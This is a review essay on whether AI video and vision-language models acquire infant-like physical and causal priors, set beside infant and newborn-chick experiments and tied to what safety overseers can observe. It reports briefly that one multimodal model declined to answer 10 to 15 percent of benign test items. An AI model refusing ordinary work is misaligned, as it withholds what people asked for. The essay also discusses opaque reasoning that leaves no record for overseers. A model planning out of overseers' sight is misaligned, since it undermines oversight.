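# Do large AI models acquire human-like physical and causal priors, and does it matter for safety?

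## Priors, intuitive physics and what overseers can observe

Intuitive physics is people's everyday expectations about how objects move, persist, support and block one another. Psychologists have studied how it develops in infants since Jean Piaget's books of the 1930s. More recently, AI researchers have applied many of the same methods to neural networks, partly to find out whether a machine can learn such expectations from data alone. The answer matters for AI safety because overseers learn a good deal about whether a system is safe from its mistakes, and a system that starts with sound expectations about the world may make fewer mistakes that they can see.

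A box at the edge of a table is a convenient test case. Suppose someone slides a solid cube, 20 centimetres on a side, outward until its centre is one centimetre past the edge. The box falls, even though about 45 percent of its base was still on the table. It would have stayed if its centre had been two centimetres further in.

An infant's expectations about that box depend on age. Baillargeon (2002), in *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Infancy*, reports that at about three months infants expect a box to stay put if it touches a platform at all, so a box that hangs slightly too far out should look safe to them. At around five months they no longer treat contact with the platform's side as enough. At about six and a half months they begin to consider how much of the base is supported, but they may require more support than the box needs. Preliminary data from Baillargeon's laboratory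 suggest that they at first treat 66 percent of the base as enough and 50 percent as too little. Older children and adults do better. Elgamal, Pasquinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial language and intuitive physics in children and adults*, showed people a puppet placing an L-shaped object partly on a table and asked whether it would fall when the puppet let go. Both adults' and four-year-olds' answers followed the object's real support fairly closely.

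*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presented current AI models with almost exactly this box. It used pairs of rendered images showing a 20-centimetre cube at the edge of a desk. The cube's centre was between 0.8 and 4.5 centimetres inside the edge in one image and the same distance past it in the other. This is a minimal pair, meaning two test items that differ only in the feature that decides the correct answer. Eleven video generators, which produce video from a first image or a text prompt, had to continue each image. The cube was one of ten simulated tasks, and across all ten no generator got both images right in more than 5.3 percent of pairs. Random guessing would get both right in 25 percent of pairs. The generators did worse because they mostly showed the same outcome for both images. Vision-language models, which take images or video and answer in text, did much better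 on scenes of this kind. Their answers changed from "stays" to "falls" as the box moved outward, though somewhat too early.

A three-month-old and a video generator can thus both get the box wrong, for reasons that may have little to do with each other.

### How the models learn, and how researchers read their expectations

Two other kinds of model are relevant here: large language models, which take in and produce text, and latent video predictors, which predict an abstract description of missing parts of a video rather than the pixels. The main latent video predictor is Meta's V-JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns video into lists of numbers. Another predicts the numbers for a part of the video that the researchers have masked, and training reduces the difference between the predicted and actual numbers. The researchers don't label the objects in the video or supply any laws of motion.

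All these models go through pretraining, the long first stage of learning. The network predicts a missing piece of text, image or video, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this across a very large dataset. Deployment is the release of the finished model for real use, where it will encounter situations that its training data did not contain.

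It takes some care to say that a model "expects" anything. As *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) points out, researchers lack direct access to the internal models of people and AI systems alike, so they often infer them from behaviour in simplified settings. With infants the behaviour is usually looking time, in violation-of-expectation tests, which compare responses to a possible event and a closely matched impossible one. With a latent video predictor it is the surprise score, which Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write as

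S = E(impossible) − E(possible),

where E is the model's average prediction error on a video. A positive score means that the model predicted the impossible video worse than its possible twin. With a vision-language model researchers read the answer, and with a video generator they look at what happens on screen.

These measures can disagree even in people. When Elgamal and colleagues asked other participants whether the L-shaped object was "on" the table, most said yes for one orientation of the object even where it would certainly have fallen. Prediction errors can also rise for reasons unrelated to physics. A scene may change in appearance without breaking any physical expectation. This perceptual novelty may raise the error as much as a vanishing ball does, so a good test has to hold it constant.

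### Two senses of "prior"

A prior is an expectation that a learner brings to a new task, whether built in or learned earlier. For neural networks, the word has two senses that are often confused. It can mean what the network's architecture favours before it has seen any data, or the expectations that a trained model brings to a new task.

Testing the same network with and without training helps separate the effects of training from those of architecture. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for V-JEPA. On a set of paired videos about support, where guessing gives 50 percent, twenty untrained networks picked out the impossible video 58.4 percent of the time on average, while five trained ones averaged 98.1 percent. Nearly all of the expectation about support therefore came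 from training. The untrained networks' small margin above guessing may be due more to the test than to the architecture, since some of these benchmarks contain simple visual differences that reveal the answer. On videos about collisions and solidity in the same set, however, the trained networks did not significantly outperform the untrained ones.

An untrained network's score captures only part of its bias. Its design can make some regularities much easier to learn than others, even if the network has no expectation about boxes at the start. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) describes a similar bias in rats, which link a taste with later sickness more easily than with an electric shock, but link sights and sounds more easily with the shock. The rats still have to learn these links, but they start out readier to learn some than others.

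*PhysicsMind* (2026), a benchmark of mechanics problems, includes an example of a prior in the trained sense. One question shows a triangular piece hanging from a string and asks where the suspension point lies relative to the centre of gravity. Two models from 2025, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, applied a general rule they already had, that a freely hanging object comes to rest with its centre of gravity directly below the point that holds it. OpenAI's o4-mini relied on the picture and placed the point to the left. The trained sense matters more for safety because developers release the trained model.

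### Physical and causal priors

Four physical expectations recur in the research. Object permanence is the expectation that an object still exists when it is out of sight. *Infants' Physical World* (Baillargeon, 2004) defines continuity as the expectation that objects exist continuously in time and space, and solidity as the expectation that two objects cannot occupy the same space at the same time. A mouse that vanishes behind one screen and emerges from another without crossing the gap violates continuity. Support is the expectation that an object will fall unless something holds it up, and the overhanging box shows that "holds" can involve a lot of detail. Baillargeon thinks continuity and solidity are more likely to be innate, while infants work out the details of support in steps.

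Causal priors concern which kinds of cause a learner considers before seeing any evidence. When a lamp goes out, an adult tries the switch and the bulb but doesn't consider repainting the wall. The rat's readiness to attribute its sickness to food is a causal prior. So is the expectation, which Versace and Vallortigara report in five-month-old infants, that an object without its own energy source starts to move only when another moving object touches it. Physical priors help a learner predict what comes next, while causal priors reduce the number of things worth trying and so should show up most clearly in systems that act.

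### Three standards for "human-like"

A claim that a model has human-like priors can mean that it has the same correct expectations as people, that it makes the same errors, or that it acquired its expectations in the same way. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others. The claim also depends on which humans the model is compared with. A model that expects an overhanging box to fall resembles an adult but not a three-month-old.

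Having the same correct expectations is the easiest standard to test. Infants partly meet it when compared with adults. They look longer at many events that adults rate as surprising, such as a ball that rolls off a table and hovers. Psychologists still dispute why they look longer (*Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*).

Errors are better evidence of how a judgement is made than accuracy is. In *Object geometry serves humans’ intuitive physics of stability*, Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024) asked adults and children aged five and six whether a tilted object at a table's edge would fall onto the table or to the ground. Both groups predicted a fall to the ground at smaller tilts than the true tipping point, a cautious error known as safe-side bias. Five computer models, including the image-recognition network ResNet-50, were more accurate than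 people and erred in the opposite direction. Training helped the models, since each one's classifier had learned from ten of the eleven objects before being tested on the last. Although ResNet-50 didn't share people's caution, its predicted tipping points mostly shifted as theirs did when the objects changed shape.

Results for the vision-language model Gemini 4 Argon are also mixed. In tests by Luo and colleagues, it predicted that ten boxes would fall when they stayed on the desk, erring in the same direction as people. But it also judged 25 collapsing block towers to be stable, so a general human-like bias towards predicting falls cannot explain its mistakes. V-JEPA was closer to people in one respect. Garrido and colleagues found that, like people, it did worse when the impossible event happened behind another object, and that its scores in those hidden conditions correlated with human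 scores.

Acquiring a prior the way humans do is the hardest standard to meet and to check. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) acknowledge in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* that looking-time results typically reveal little about how infants acquired an expectation. For the overhanging box, Baillargeon proposes that infants learn from failure. Adults usually set things down safely, so an infant who only watches rarely sees an object fall off its support. At about six months, infants learn to sit unaided and begin to put things down themselves. Some of those things fall, and the infants start looking for the reason.

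V-JEPA predicts the future only as an observer, without handling objects, and its training video is quite unlike what a child sees. Xu and Cai trained a version on recordings from cameras worn on the heads of infants and young children, which provided about 2.7 million clips, counting repeats. An earlier V-JEPA was trained on about 276 million from general video datasets. Even the head-camera footage is an imperfect match, because it begins at six months, and infants detect some violations of continuity and solidity at two and a half months. Garrido and colleagues conclude from V-JEPA's success that a system can acquire intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't establish whether infants do the same.

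A system can be highly accurate without making human-like errors or using a human-like method. Luo and colleagues gave Gemini 4 Argon a programming environment and had it write code to measure each image before answering. With this method, which no infant uses, it got every box right across a fine-grained series of positions and showed none of the human bias near the edge.

### What overseers can see

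An overseer is a developer, evaluator or regulator who judges whether a system is safe to release or keep running. Much of what overseers know about a system comes from watching it go wrong. Visible trial and error means failed attempts that overseers can see and record, such as a robot dropping a cup twice before it finds the right grip. An observable failure is an error or harmful act that testing or monitoring reveals. The two only partly overlap, because a cup dropped in practice may reveal nothing about danger, and a system can do something harmful on its first attempt.

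Good priors reduce the need for trial and error. Versace and Vallortigara note that unlearned knowledge appears in short-lived species for which learning by trial and error could be too great a disadvantage. Fruit flies with no experience of fruit prefer to lay their eggs where there is limonene, a chemical that helps protect the eggs from parasitic wasps. For AI systems, the corresponding measure is action efficiency, which compares how many actions a system and people need to solve an unfamiliar task.

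A model can make many more errors than an overseer sees. During pretraining a network makes an enormous number, but they exist as numbers in a training process, and nobody watching would recognise a misjudged box among them. A trained model can also make and correct errors while it works. The code-writing version of Gemini 4 Argon saved an early estimate to a file and overwrote it as its measurements improved. In 56 of 780 runs the final answer differed from the first, and in 52 of those the first was wrong and the final one was correct. An overseer could have found and studied these 52 mistakes by keeping the earlier versions of the file, but not by reading only the final answers.

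Language models often leave another kind of record, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Opaque reasoning is computation that affects the answer but does not appear in text people can read. An overseer can find a bad plan that a model tried out and rejected in its chain of thought, but has no text to check if the model did this in opaque reasoning.

Whether large AI models acquire human-like physical and causal priors is therefore several questions, including whether their expectations are correct, whether they share people's errors, and whether they learn as children do. The answers may differ from one question to another and between types of model, and safety depends more on some of the answers than on others. Correct expectations would reduce the number of failures, however a model learned them. Shared errors would help overseers, who could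 use their own intuitions to guess where a model will go wrong. The way a model learns determines how much of the learning overseers can observe. A loss of visible failures is a safety concern only if the model's expectations hold up in unfamiliar situations and overseers depend on the particular failures that those expectations remove. The video generators that cannot tell a safe box from a falling one do not yet meet the first condition, at least for boxes.

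## Experiments with infants and newborn chicks

Piaget observed that infants younger than eight or nine months usually fail to search for an object they have just watched someone hide, and concluded that they could not yet represent an object they could not see. In the 1970s, the psychologist T. G. R. Bower objected that such infants might lack only the motor skills to search. His own tests did not require searching, but other researchers found flaws in them or could not replicate the results. These problems did not refute his objection, and in 1985 Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman tried to answer Piaget with an experiment that measured only how long infants looked.

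### A looking-time study, step by step

Their apparatus was a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. The experimenters first habituated the infants, who were five and a half months old, by repeating the same event until each infant's looking time fell to a preset level, commonly half its starting value. In such studies, a trial usually ends once the infant has looked away for about two seconds.

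The experimenters then put a box in the screen's path and showed two test events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped at 120 degrees, where the box would block it. In the impossible event, the screen rotated the full 180 degrees, as though the box were not there. Infants looked longer at the impossible event.

Novelty alone would have produced the opposite result, because the impossible event repeated the swing that had already bored the infants, while the possible event showed them a new, shorter one. To check whether infants simply prefer a full swing to a partial one, the experimenters also showed the same two swings with the box out of the way. Neither event was now impossible, and the difference in looking disappeared. Margoni and colleagues report that Baillargeon later found the effect at four and a half months, and at three and a half months among infants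 who habituated quickly. The drawbridge experiment tests object permanence and solidity together, since an infant must expect both that the box still exists behind the screen and that the screen cannot pass through it.

In 1992, Spelke and colleagues used a rolling ball to test infants' expectations about solidity. Infants watched the ball roll behind a screen, which then lifted to show it resting against the far wall. Once the infants had habituated, the experimenters added a barrier in the ball's path. The screen now lifted to show the ball either against the barrier or beyond it, at the far wall. Here too the impossible outcome was the familiar one, since every earlier trial had ended with the ball at the far wall. Infants of two and a half months looked longer at the impossible outcome.

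Some of the best evidence comes from experiments that give infants an explanation for a seemingly impossible event. Baillargeon and Graber moved a tall toy rabbit behind a screen with a window in its upper half. The rabbit should have appeared in the window but didn't. Infants of five and a half months looked longer at this than at a short rabbit making the same trip. Other infants first saw two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen. They looked equally long at both events, presumably because they had worked out that one rabbit went behind the screen and another came out. It is hard to see how a preference for tall rabbits could explain the difference between the two groups.

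Infants also seem to distinguish a cause from a mere sequence of movements. In 1987 Leslie and Keeble habituated six-month-olds to one of two films. In one, a brick moved up to another and touched it, and the second brick moved off at once. In the other, the second brick moved off only after a delay. The experimenters then played each film backwards. Reversing either film changes the direction and order of movement, but reversing the first also changes which brick pushes which. Infants' looking time rose more when the film with the immediate launch was reversed, which suggests they had registered the push itself.

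The age at which this appears is less certain. *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* (Paulus, 2022) describes a 1990 study in which Oakes and Cohen found that ten-month-olds told causal events from non-causal ones. But *Great expectations*, by Stahl and Kibbe, lists that study among those whose stimuli differed in crucial ways from the originals. By 11 months, infants also have expectations about the strength of a push. Kotovsky and Baillargeon showed infants a medium-sized cylinder rolling down a ramp and knocking a toy bug halfway along a track. Infants then looked longer if a small cylinder sent the bug all the way to the end than if a large one did. When the medium cylinder had sent the bug to the end, they looked equally long in both cases, since nothing then ruled out the small cylinder doing the same. These studies concern what infants see in a single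 collision, a more modest ability than working out an unknown cause from evidence.

### Unexpected or merely new?

The drawbridge experiment drew criticism almost from the start, mostly about perceptual novelty and other visual attractions. Sirois and Jackson ran a fuller version in which some infants habituated to the 180-degree swing and others to the 120-degree swing. According to *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* (Pätzold and Liszkowski, 2020), they replicated the original effect, but infants also looked longer at the 180-degree swing regardless of which swing they had habituated to, and longer whenever there was a box on the stage. A general preference for the 180-degree swing would be enough to make infants look longer at the impossible event. But that preference should also have appeared in the original control condition, and it did not, so the two sets of results are hard to reconcile.

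*Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation of expectation* (Dunn and Bremner, 2016) compared infants' responses to novel and impossible events. In the study, 20 six-month-olds watched a hand put a toy, either a hedgehog or a snail, behind a screen, which then dropped to reveal the toy. After habituation, half the infants saw the hand hide a new toy and the screen drop to reveal it. The other half saw the hand hide the familiar toy and the screen drop to reveal the other one. Looking time rose in both groups and did not distinguish them, but infants looked at their parent more often after the impossible switch (1.9 times on average) than after the new toy (1.1 times). The study is small, with ten infants in each group, but it shows that longer looking alone can leave open whether infants are responding to novelty or impossibility.

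A much larger body of data is available. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 published and unpublished studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. From each study they took two differences in looking time:

violation effect = looking(unexpected event) − looking(expected event)

novelty effect = looking(expected event) − looking(last habituation event)

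The second measures novelty because the expected test event looks different from the habituation event but breaks no expectation. To compare effects across studies, they expressed each as a standardised mean difference, the difference in looking time divided by the spread of looking times.

| | Violation effect | Novelty effect |
|---|---|---|
| Extra looking | 2.1 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Standardised effect (95% interval) | 0.290 (0.208 to 0.372) | 0.239 (0.109 to 0.369) |
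| Studies with an effect above zero | 62 of 76 | 49 of 76 |
| What predicted its size | Age: smaller in older infants | Habituation: larger in studies that habituated infants fully |

The two effects are both small and about equally large, but they have different predictors. Kunin and colleagues found larger novelty effects, but not larger violation effects, in studies that habituated infants fully instead of showing them a fixed number of trials. Similarly, individual infants who habituated faster responded more to a new sight, but no more to an unexpected one. If infants who look longer at impossible events were just reacting to novelty again, whatever strengthened one effect should also have strengthened the other. Kunin and colleagues consider this difference their strongest evidence that the two responses are distinct.

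The evidence for publication bias is mixed. One test found that imprecise studies tended to report larger violation effects, which would happen if small or negative results had gone unpublished, while another test found no bias. Two methods of correcting for bias lower the violation effect to 0.166 and 0.228, both still clearly above zero.

These numbers should be applied to intuitive physics with some care. The meta-analysis pools studies of physical events with studies of how agents behave, such as whether a person reaches for the same toy as before, and most of the papers are of the second kind. Kunin and colleagues detected no difference between the two domains. But the 33 papers they included don't cover the 1985 drawbridge experiment or Spelke's 1992 solidity study, so 0.290 describes the method in general and does not confirm those two results. Older infants also show a smaller violation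 effect than younger ones, though they presumably don't know less about objects, so the size of a looking response is a poor gauge of how firmly an infant holds an expectation.

### Should psychologists give the method up?

Paulus argues that violation-of-expectation studies require more assumptions than simpler looking-time studies. If newborns look longer at their mother's face than at a stranger's, a researcher needs almost no theory to conclude that they can tell the two apart. To interpret a violation-of-expectation study, a researcher must assume that infants attend to the intended feature, that longer looking means surprise, and that the surprise comes from the particular piece of knowledge under test. Paulus considers the last two assumptions weak, because people also stare out of fear, desire or disgust, and they can know something without being surprised when events contradict it.

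Schöner and Thelen offer a rival explanation for the most famous result, the drawbridge findings. Their mathematical model of infant looking contains only processes of activation and inhibition, with no knowledge of objects, yet it reproduced the findings and predicted some order effects that had puzzled researchers. Paulus adds that nobody can check looking-time findings against everyday life, because infants show little sign there of the abilities that researchers attribute to them. If infants do have these abilities, they resemble patients with locked-in syndrome, who can express what they know only with their eyes.

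Stahl and Kibbe reply that critics tend to explain away experiments one at a time, with a new perceptual explanation for each, and neglect the pattern across many different set-ups. They also point to how infants behave after seeing an event that seems physically impossible. In experiments by Stahl and Feigenson, infants saw a toy car appear to pass through a wall or float in mid-air, and then got the car to play with. Those who had seen it pass through the wall were more likely to bang it, and those who had seen it float were more likely to drop it. In a later study, when infants saw a hole in the wall that explained the event, they no longer preferred the toy that had seemed to pass through the wall.

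The play experiments are a good answer to the complaint that looking might mean anything, because infants banged or dropped the toy depending on which law it seemed to break. They are a less complete answer for young infants, since the children in the original experiments were 11 months old and a two-month-old cannot bang a toy car on a table to check whether it is solid. The complaint that critics explain only one experiment at a time is fair when they reject the whole method, but a model that explains the drawbridge result weakens that result as evidence even if it doesn't explain the rabbit result.

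Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, who defend the method, concede that a difference in looking time is never enough by itself to show that infants have the expectation being tested. They agree that researchers have to run controls. Some controls keep the eye-catching feature but remove the violation, as the drawbridge control did. Others test whether a simpler expectation could explain the result. The three researchers also describe many reasons why infants who have an expectation might fail to show it, including poor depth cues, events that happen too fast, too many warm-up trials and tiredness.

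Such a list can excuse almost any failure. Paulus stresses that if every negative result shows only that the test was too hard, no result could count against the claim that infants have the knowledge being tested. An excuse is more convincing when researchers test it. In one study, six-and-a-half-month-olds repeatedly watched a ball go into a wide, short container. They then failed to notice when a ball went into a tall container half as wide as the ball, which infants of that age can normally detect. The researchers suspected that the repetition had made the infants stop paying close attention. If so, a warm-up without a container should restore the infants' ability to notice, a prediction that could have failed. When the researchers made this change, the infants noticed.

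On balance, the record supports continuing to use looking-time experiments, but no longer basing a large claim on a single result. The claims about objects have stronger evidence than many of the social ones because they draw on several kinds of behaviour, although the results don't all agree.

### When other measures disagree

Pupils widen with mental effort as well as in dim light, so they offer a second way to detect surprise. Pätzold and Liszkowski measured infants' pupils in a design that avoids many of the drawbridge experiment's problems. A toy on a screen slid into an open doorway and either stopped there or continued out of sight on the other side. A door then closed for two seconds and opened to show an empty doorway. The final picture was the same in both cases, but the toy's absence was impossible only if it had stopped in the doorway.

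The pupils of 19 infants aged 18 months were wider after the impossible disappearance, while those of 28 infants aged 10 months showed no difference. The direct comparison of the two groups was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.070), so the study doesn't firmly establish that they differ, or that object permanence develops between those ages. The younger infants' pupils did respond to whether the doorway held a toy, so the equipment could detect changes in their pupils.

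Pätzold and Liszkowski suggest that young infants don't track hidden objects automatically, but only when an object matters to them. Their study had no warm-up trials to make the toy matter. This explanation would fit with evidence that six-month-olds reach for objects in the dark, since an infant who is about to grab something has a reason to keep it in mind. If they are right, object permanence is more like a skill that infants use in some situations than a fact they know.

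The disagreement is greatest for searching. In Piaget's best-known demonstration, the A-not-B error, an experimenter hides a toy several times at one place, A, and a nine-month-old finds it there each time. The experimenter then hides it at B in full view of the infant, who often searches at A again. Yet in looking studies, eight-month-olds look longer when someone retrieves an object from the wrong one of two hiding places. *Investigating the social environment of the A-not-B search task* (Dunn and Bremner, 2019) reviews the attempts to explain this difference.

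Piaget thought infants make this error because their grasp of the hidden object is still fragile. Diamond proposed instead that infants have to remember B during the wait while holding back a well-practised reach to A, and looking tasks require less memory. In support of this, infants make more errors when the experimenter makes them wait before searching. But they also make the error when the toy is uncovered at B and they have nothing to remember. Smith, Thelen and colleagues can explain this because, on their account, a reach depends on many influences, including traces of earlier reaches. An infant who only watches has no earlier reaches to overcome.

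Topál and colleagues attributed the A-not-B error to the experimenter's behaviour. Experimenters smile, make eye contact and talk to the baby while hiding the toy, and the baby may take this as a lesson that toys belong at A. When the experimenter did this, 81 percent of infants made the error, compared with 48 percent when the experimenter sat sideways and did not communicate, and 41 percent when no person was visible. However, the two lower figures are close to what random searching would give, so the unusual setups may simply have distracted the infants.

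Dunn and Bremner kept the normal A-not-B procedure and changed only where the experimenter looked. Few of their nine-month-olds searched wrongly when the experimenter looked at B, and those who saw the experimenter look at A made longer runs of errors. After a wrong search, infants also tended to look up at the experimenter, which Dunn and Bremner interpret as a sign that they had expected to find the toy there. If so, this counts against the idea that infants know where the toy is but reach to the wrong place. The A-not-B error is also a poor test of object permanence, because it depends so much on the adult.

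Toddlers' searches are harder to explain in this way. In 2000 Berthier and colleagues rolled a ball behind a screen with four doors. A wall behind the screen stopped the ball, and part of the wall was visible, so a child who understood solidity could tell which door to open. Three-year-olds chose the right door reliably. Children aged two and two and a half did not, although they could retrieve a toy they had seen someone hide behind one of the doors. Yet Spelke's infants had apparently known at two and a half months that a ball stops at a barrier.

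One explanation is that looking tests overestimate what infants understand. Another is that the tasks require different abilities. Margoni and colleagues distinguish between predicting an outcome and recognising afterwards that it doesn't fit. An infant needs only the second ability to look longer at a ball beyond a barrier, but the toddler at the four doors has to work out in advance where the ball will stop and use that to choose a door. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Even if the second is, an expectation that is good enough to produce surprise may be of little use for deciding what to do.

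### Chicks raised in artificial worlds

Even a baby of two and a half months has spent about ten weeks watching objects pass behind one another, and Versace and Vallortigara point out that the infant results fit rapid early learning as well as unlearned ability. Researchers can't raise a baby in a world without hidden objects to find out which explains the results, but they can raise a chick in one, by hatching it in darkness and controlling everything it sees from then on. A chick can also walk on its first day, and it imprints, meaning it becomes attached to the first conspicuous object it meets and tries to stay near it. If that object disappears, the chick looks for it, so where the chick walks shows where it expects the object to be.

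Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, took chicks that had imprinted on an object, made the object disappear, and gave them a choice of two screens that differed in height, width or slant. The chicks consistently chose the only screen that could have concealed the object, even when the researchers had never let them touch or peck it.

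Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, controlled the chicks' whole visual world with video-game software. In their first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with a single virtual object that never passed behind anything. Then two screens rose, one on each side of the object. In some trials the object moved behind one of the screens. In others a screen slid over to cover the object and carried it back to the side. For the next two minutes the researchers recorded which screen the chick stayed near. In the first minute, all eight chicks preferred the screen hiding the object when the object had moved, and seven of the eight preferred it when the screen had moved. The preference was much weaker in the second minute.

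The second experiment gave some chicks evidence against object permanence. Four chicks grew up in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the same one. For another four, it always came out from behind the opposite screen, as if it had teleported while out of sight. This was just as predictable, and the chicks saw it thousands of times. In the test, the screens stayed up, and all eight chicks waited by the screen that the object had gone behind, including the four that had never seen it reappear there.

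Each experiment used only eight chicks, although each chick completed more than a thousand trials on average. A simpler rule could also explain the results, since a chick that always walked towards the last thing it saw moving would have passed all of these tests. That rule would not have worked in the 2011 study, where chicks had to choose by the shape of the screen, so the two studies together are stronger evidence than either is alone. However, the review *Thinking chickens* notes that chicks have trouble predicting where a ball will come to rest from the direction it was moving before it went out of sight.

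Experience can affect object permanence in chicks. Wood and colleagues note that chicks reared with an object that jumps about in plain view develop impaired object permanence, although the hidden jumps had no effect. An ability present at hatching may also have been learned. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retina as compact patches that move along continuous paths, rather like objects. Wood and colleagues suggest that the developing brain may learn from these waves, and that a critical period then fixes the result. In neural network terms, this would be a prior that comes partly from training on data the animal generates itself.

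Chicks also allow a fairer comparison with neural networks than human infants do, because a network can be given nearly the same visual experience as a chick. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. In the original experiment, 35 chicks each spent a week with one object that turned through only 60 degrees. They could then tell it from an unfamiliar object across 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new. Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chicks' chambers in a game engine, recorded 10,000 images from an agent moving around inside, and trained several kinds of network on those images alone, without labels. With a simple classifier added afterwards, the networks identified the object from new viewpoints 68.5 to 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

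Some of that success did not come from training. Without any training, a 10-layer network scored 60.1 percent and a 34-layer network scored 76.1 percent. With the best training method, the smaller network reached 88.9 percent, while the larger one gained only about four points. A strong architecture and extensive learning could therefore partly substitute for each other.

The comparison is limited because the classifier learned from labelled images covering 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, which no chick had. When it learned from only one range, it did worse, though still better than chance. Recognising an object from a new angle also differs from expecting it to exist when hidden. But the experiment weakens a common argument for innate knowledge, that a newborn's experience is too limited to learn from. Even in a chamber with a single object, an animal that moves around sees thousands of different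 views. Researchers are pursuing the same idea with human experience by training video models on recordings from children's head cameras.

### What this means for testing models

Researchers who test AI models for intuitive physics face much the same problem as Baillargeon did in 1985. They can easily record the subject's behaviour, but more than one process could have produced it. In 2025 Rane and colleagues proposed that people who evaluate language models should learn from research on animal cognition. They set out five principles and applied them to transitive inference, the step from "A is above B and B is above C" to "A is above C". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar argument that year, drawing on research with babies as well as animals.

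Closely matching the possible and impossible videos helps, but a stricter control keeps the suspicious feature and removes the violation. Suppose a model's surprise score is high when a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen lifts to reveal an empty stage. In the control video, the ball rolls past the far side of the screen and out of view before the screen lifts to reveal the same empty stage. If the score is just as high, the model is reacting to the empty stage, and the score is not evidence about object permanence. Pätzold and Liszkowski's doorway works in this way.

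The stimuli also need to vary, because every set-up has its own quirks. Researchers argued for twenty years about whether babies like watching a screen swing through its full range, and the argument would have mattered less if they had relied less on that one set-up. For models, this means changing the objects, speeds, backgrounds and camera angles while keeping the physical principle the same. Margoni and colleagues mention benchmarks built to test whether a model has learned a rule that carries over to new events or only something superficial, and in 2024 they described the results as mixed.

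Failures need controls too, since the ten-month-olds' result would be nearly impossible to interpret if the same test had not worked at 18 months. Likewise, before concluding that a model lacks an expectation, a tester should show that another model can pass the test, or that the same model can pass an easier version. The comparison should also include an untrained copy of the network, as with V-JEPA. Pandey and colleagues' 34-layer network would have seemed to be a capable learner if it had not been tested before training.

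Finally, testers should use more than one measure, and at least one should require the model to act. Looking times, pupil measurements and searches gave different results about the same infants' knowledge, and there is no reason to assume that prediction errors, written answers and actions will agree any better in a model. Actions matter most for safety, because a model may detect that a ball has gone through a wall and still act wrongly, like a two-year-old who opens the wrong one of four doors.

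## Surprise measurements in video models

Researchers use prediction error to measure surprise in a video model, since they can't measure how long it looks at a scene. A latent video predictor such as V-JEPA predicts a representation of upcoming frames, and the error is the difference between that prediction and the representation of the actual frames.

### From looking time to a number

V-JEPA also has a second encoder, whose parameters are a running average of the first encoder's. During training, the second encoder processes the unmasked clip, and its output is the predictor's target. Each training clip has 16 frames and lasts about three seconds. The masks usually cover large blocks of the picture from the first frame to the last.

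For a violation-of-expectation test, researchers freeze the networks and hide the future instead. The model receives a few frames of context and predicts the description of the frames that come next. Garrido and colleagues define the surprise at time t as

S(t) = ‖P(t) − A(t)‖₁

where P(t) is the list of numbers the predictor produces for the coming frames and A(t) is the list the encoder produces from the frames themselves. The double bars combine the absolute differences between matching entries. The calculation moves forward two frames at a time. The average of S(t) over a video is the error E that goes into the surprise score, and the model passes if that score is positive, which would happen half the time by luck.

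Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, and the screen lifts to reveal either the ball or an empty floor. The two videos are identical until the screen lifts, so the model's prediction errors up to that point cancel out. The model also predicts the same outcome for both videos, so the score depends on which outcome is closer to that prediction.

Surprise scores are small compared with prediction error. On object permanence in IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes, V-JEPA's error on the possible videos averaged about 0.56, while its surprise score averaged 0.008, or 1.4 percent of that. Nearly all of the error comes from events unrelated to impossibility, such as an object entering the scene, and only closely matching the possible and impossible videos removes it.

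The task is much harder when the possible and impossible videos aren't matched. On IntPhys's private test set, the larger V-JEPA model picked the wrong video in 0.3 percent of matched object permanence pairs. When Garrido and colleagues compared videos from different scenes, using each video's highest error instead of its average, the model was wrong 19 percent of the time and people were wrong 24 percent of the time. A smaller V-JEPA model went from 1.4 percent wrong to 40 percent, which is close to guessing. A high score on matched pairs therefore doesn't mean that a model could recognize an impossible event without a matching possible one for comparison, as an observer in the world would have to.

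### V-JEPA's results on three test sets

Garrido and colleagues used three collections of paired videos. IntPhys and GRASP are both simulated. IntPhys covers object permanence, continuity and the constancy of shape, while GRASP covers a wider range of properties, including support, inertia and collisions. The third, InfLevel, consists of real footage. *Is AI smarter than an infant?*, by Weihs and Kembhavi, describes how they designed it with developmental psychologists to test continuity, solidity and gravity. The first models they tested did badly, and some rated a dropped pen that floated as less unusual than one that fell.

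V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98 percent of pairs on IntPhys, 66 percent on GRASP and 62 percent on InfLevel, without training on any of the three. VideoMAEv2, a comparable model that predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two multimodal language models from 2024, Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The language models were shown both videos and asked to name the impossible one. Gemini declined to choose in 10 to 15 percent of cases, which counted as errors. The untrained networks were close to chance on IntPhys. On object permanence they averaged 51.4 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for five trained copies of the smaller V-JEPA.

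The average scores hide large differences between concepts. On GRASP, training brought no significant gain on concepts including colour constancy, solidity and collisions, and on InfLevel it brought none on gravity or solidity. This pattern is strange for a supposedly infant-like learner, because V-JEPA was nearly perfect on support, and infants work out the details of support months after they first respond to violations of solidity.

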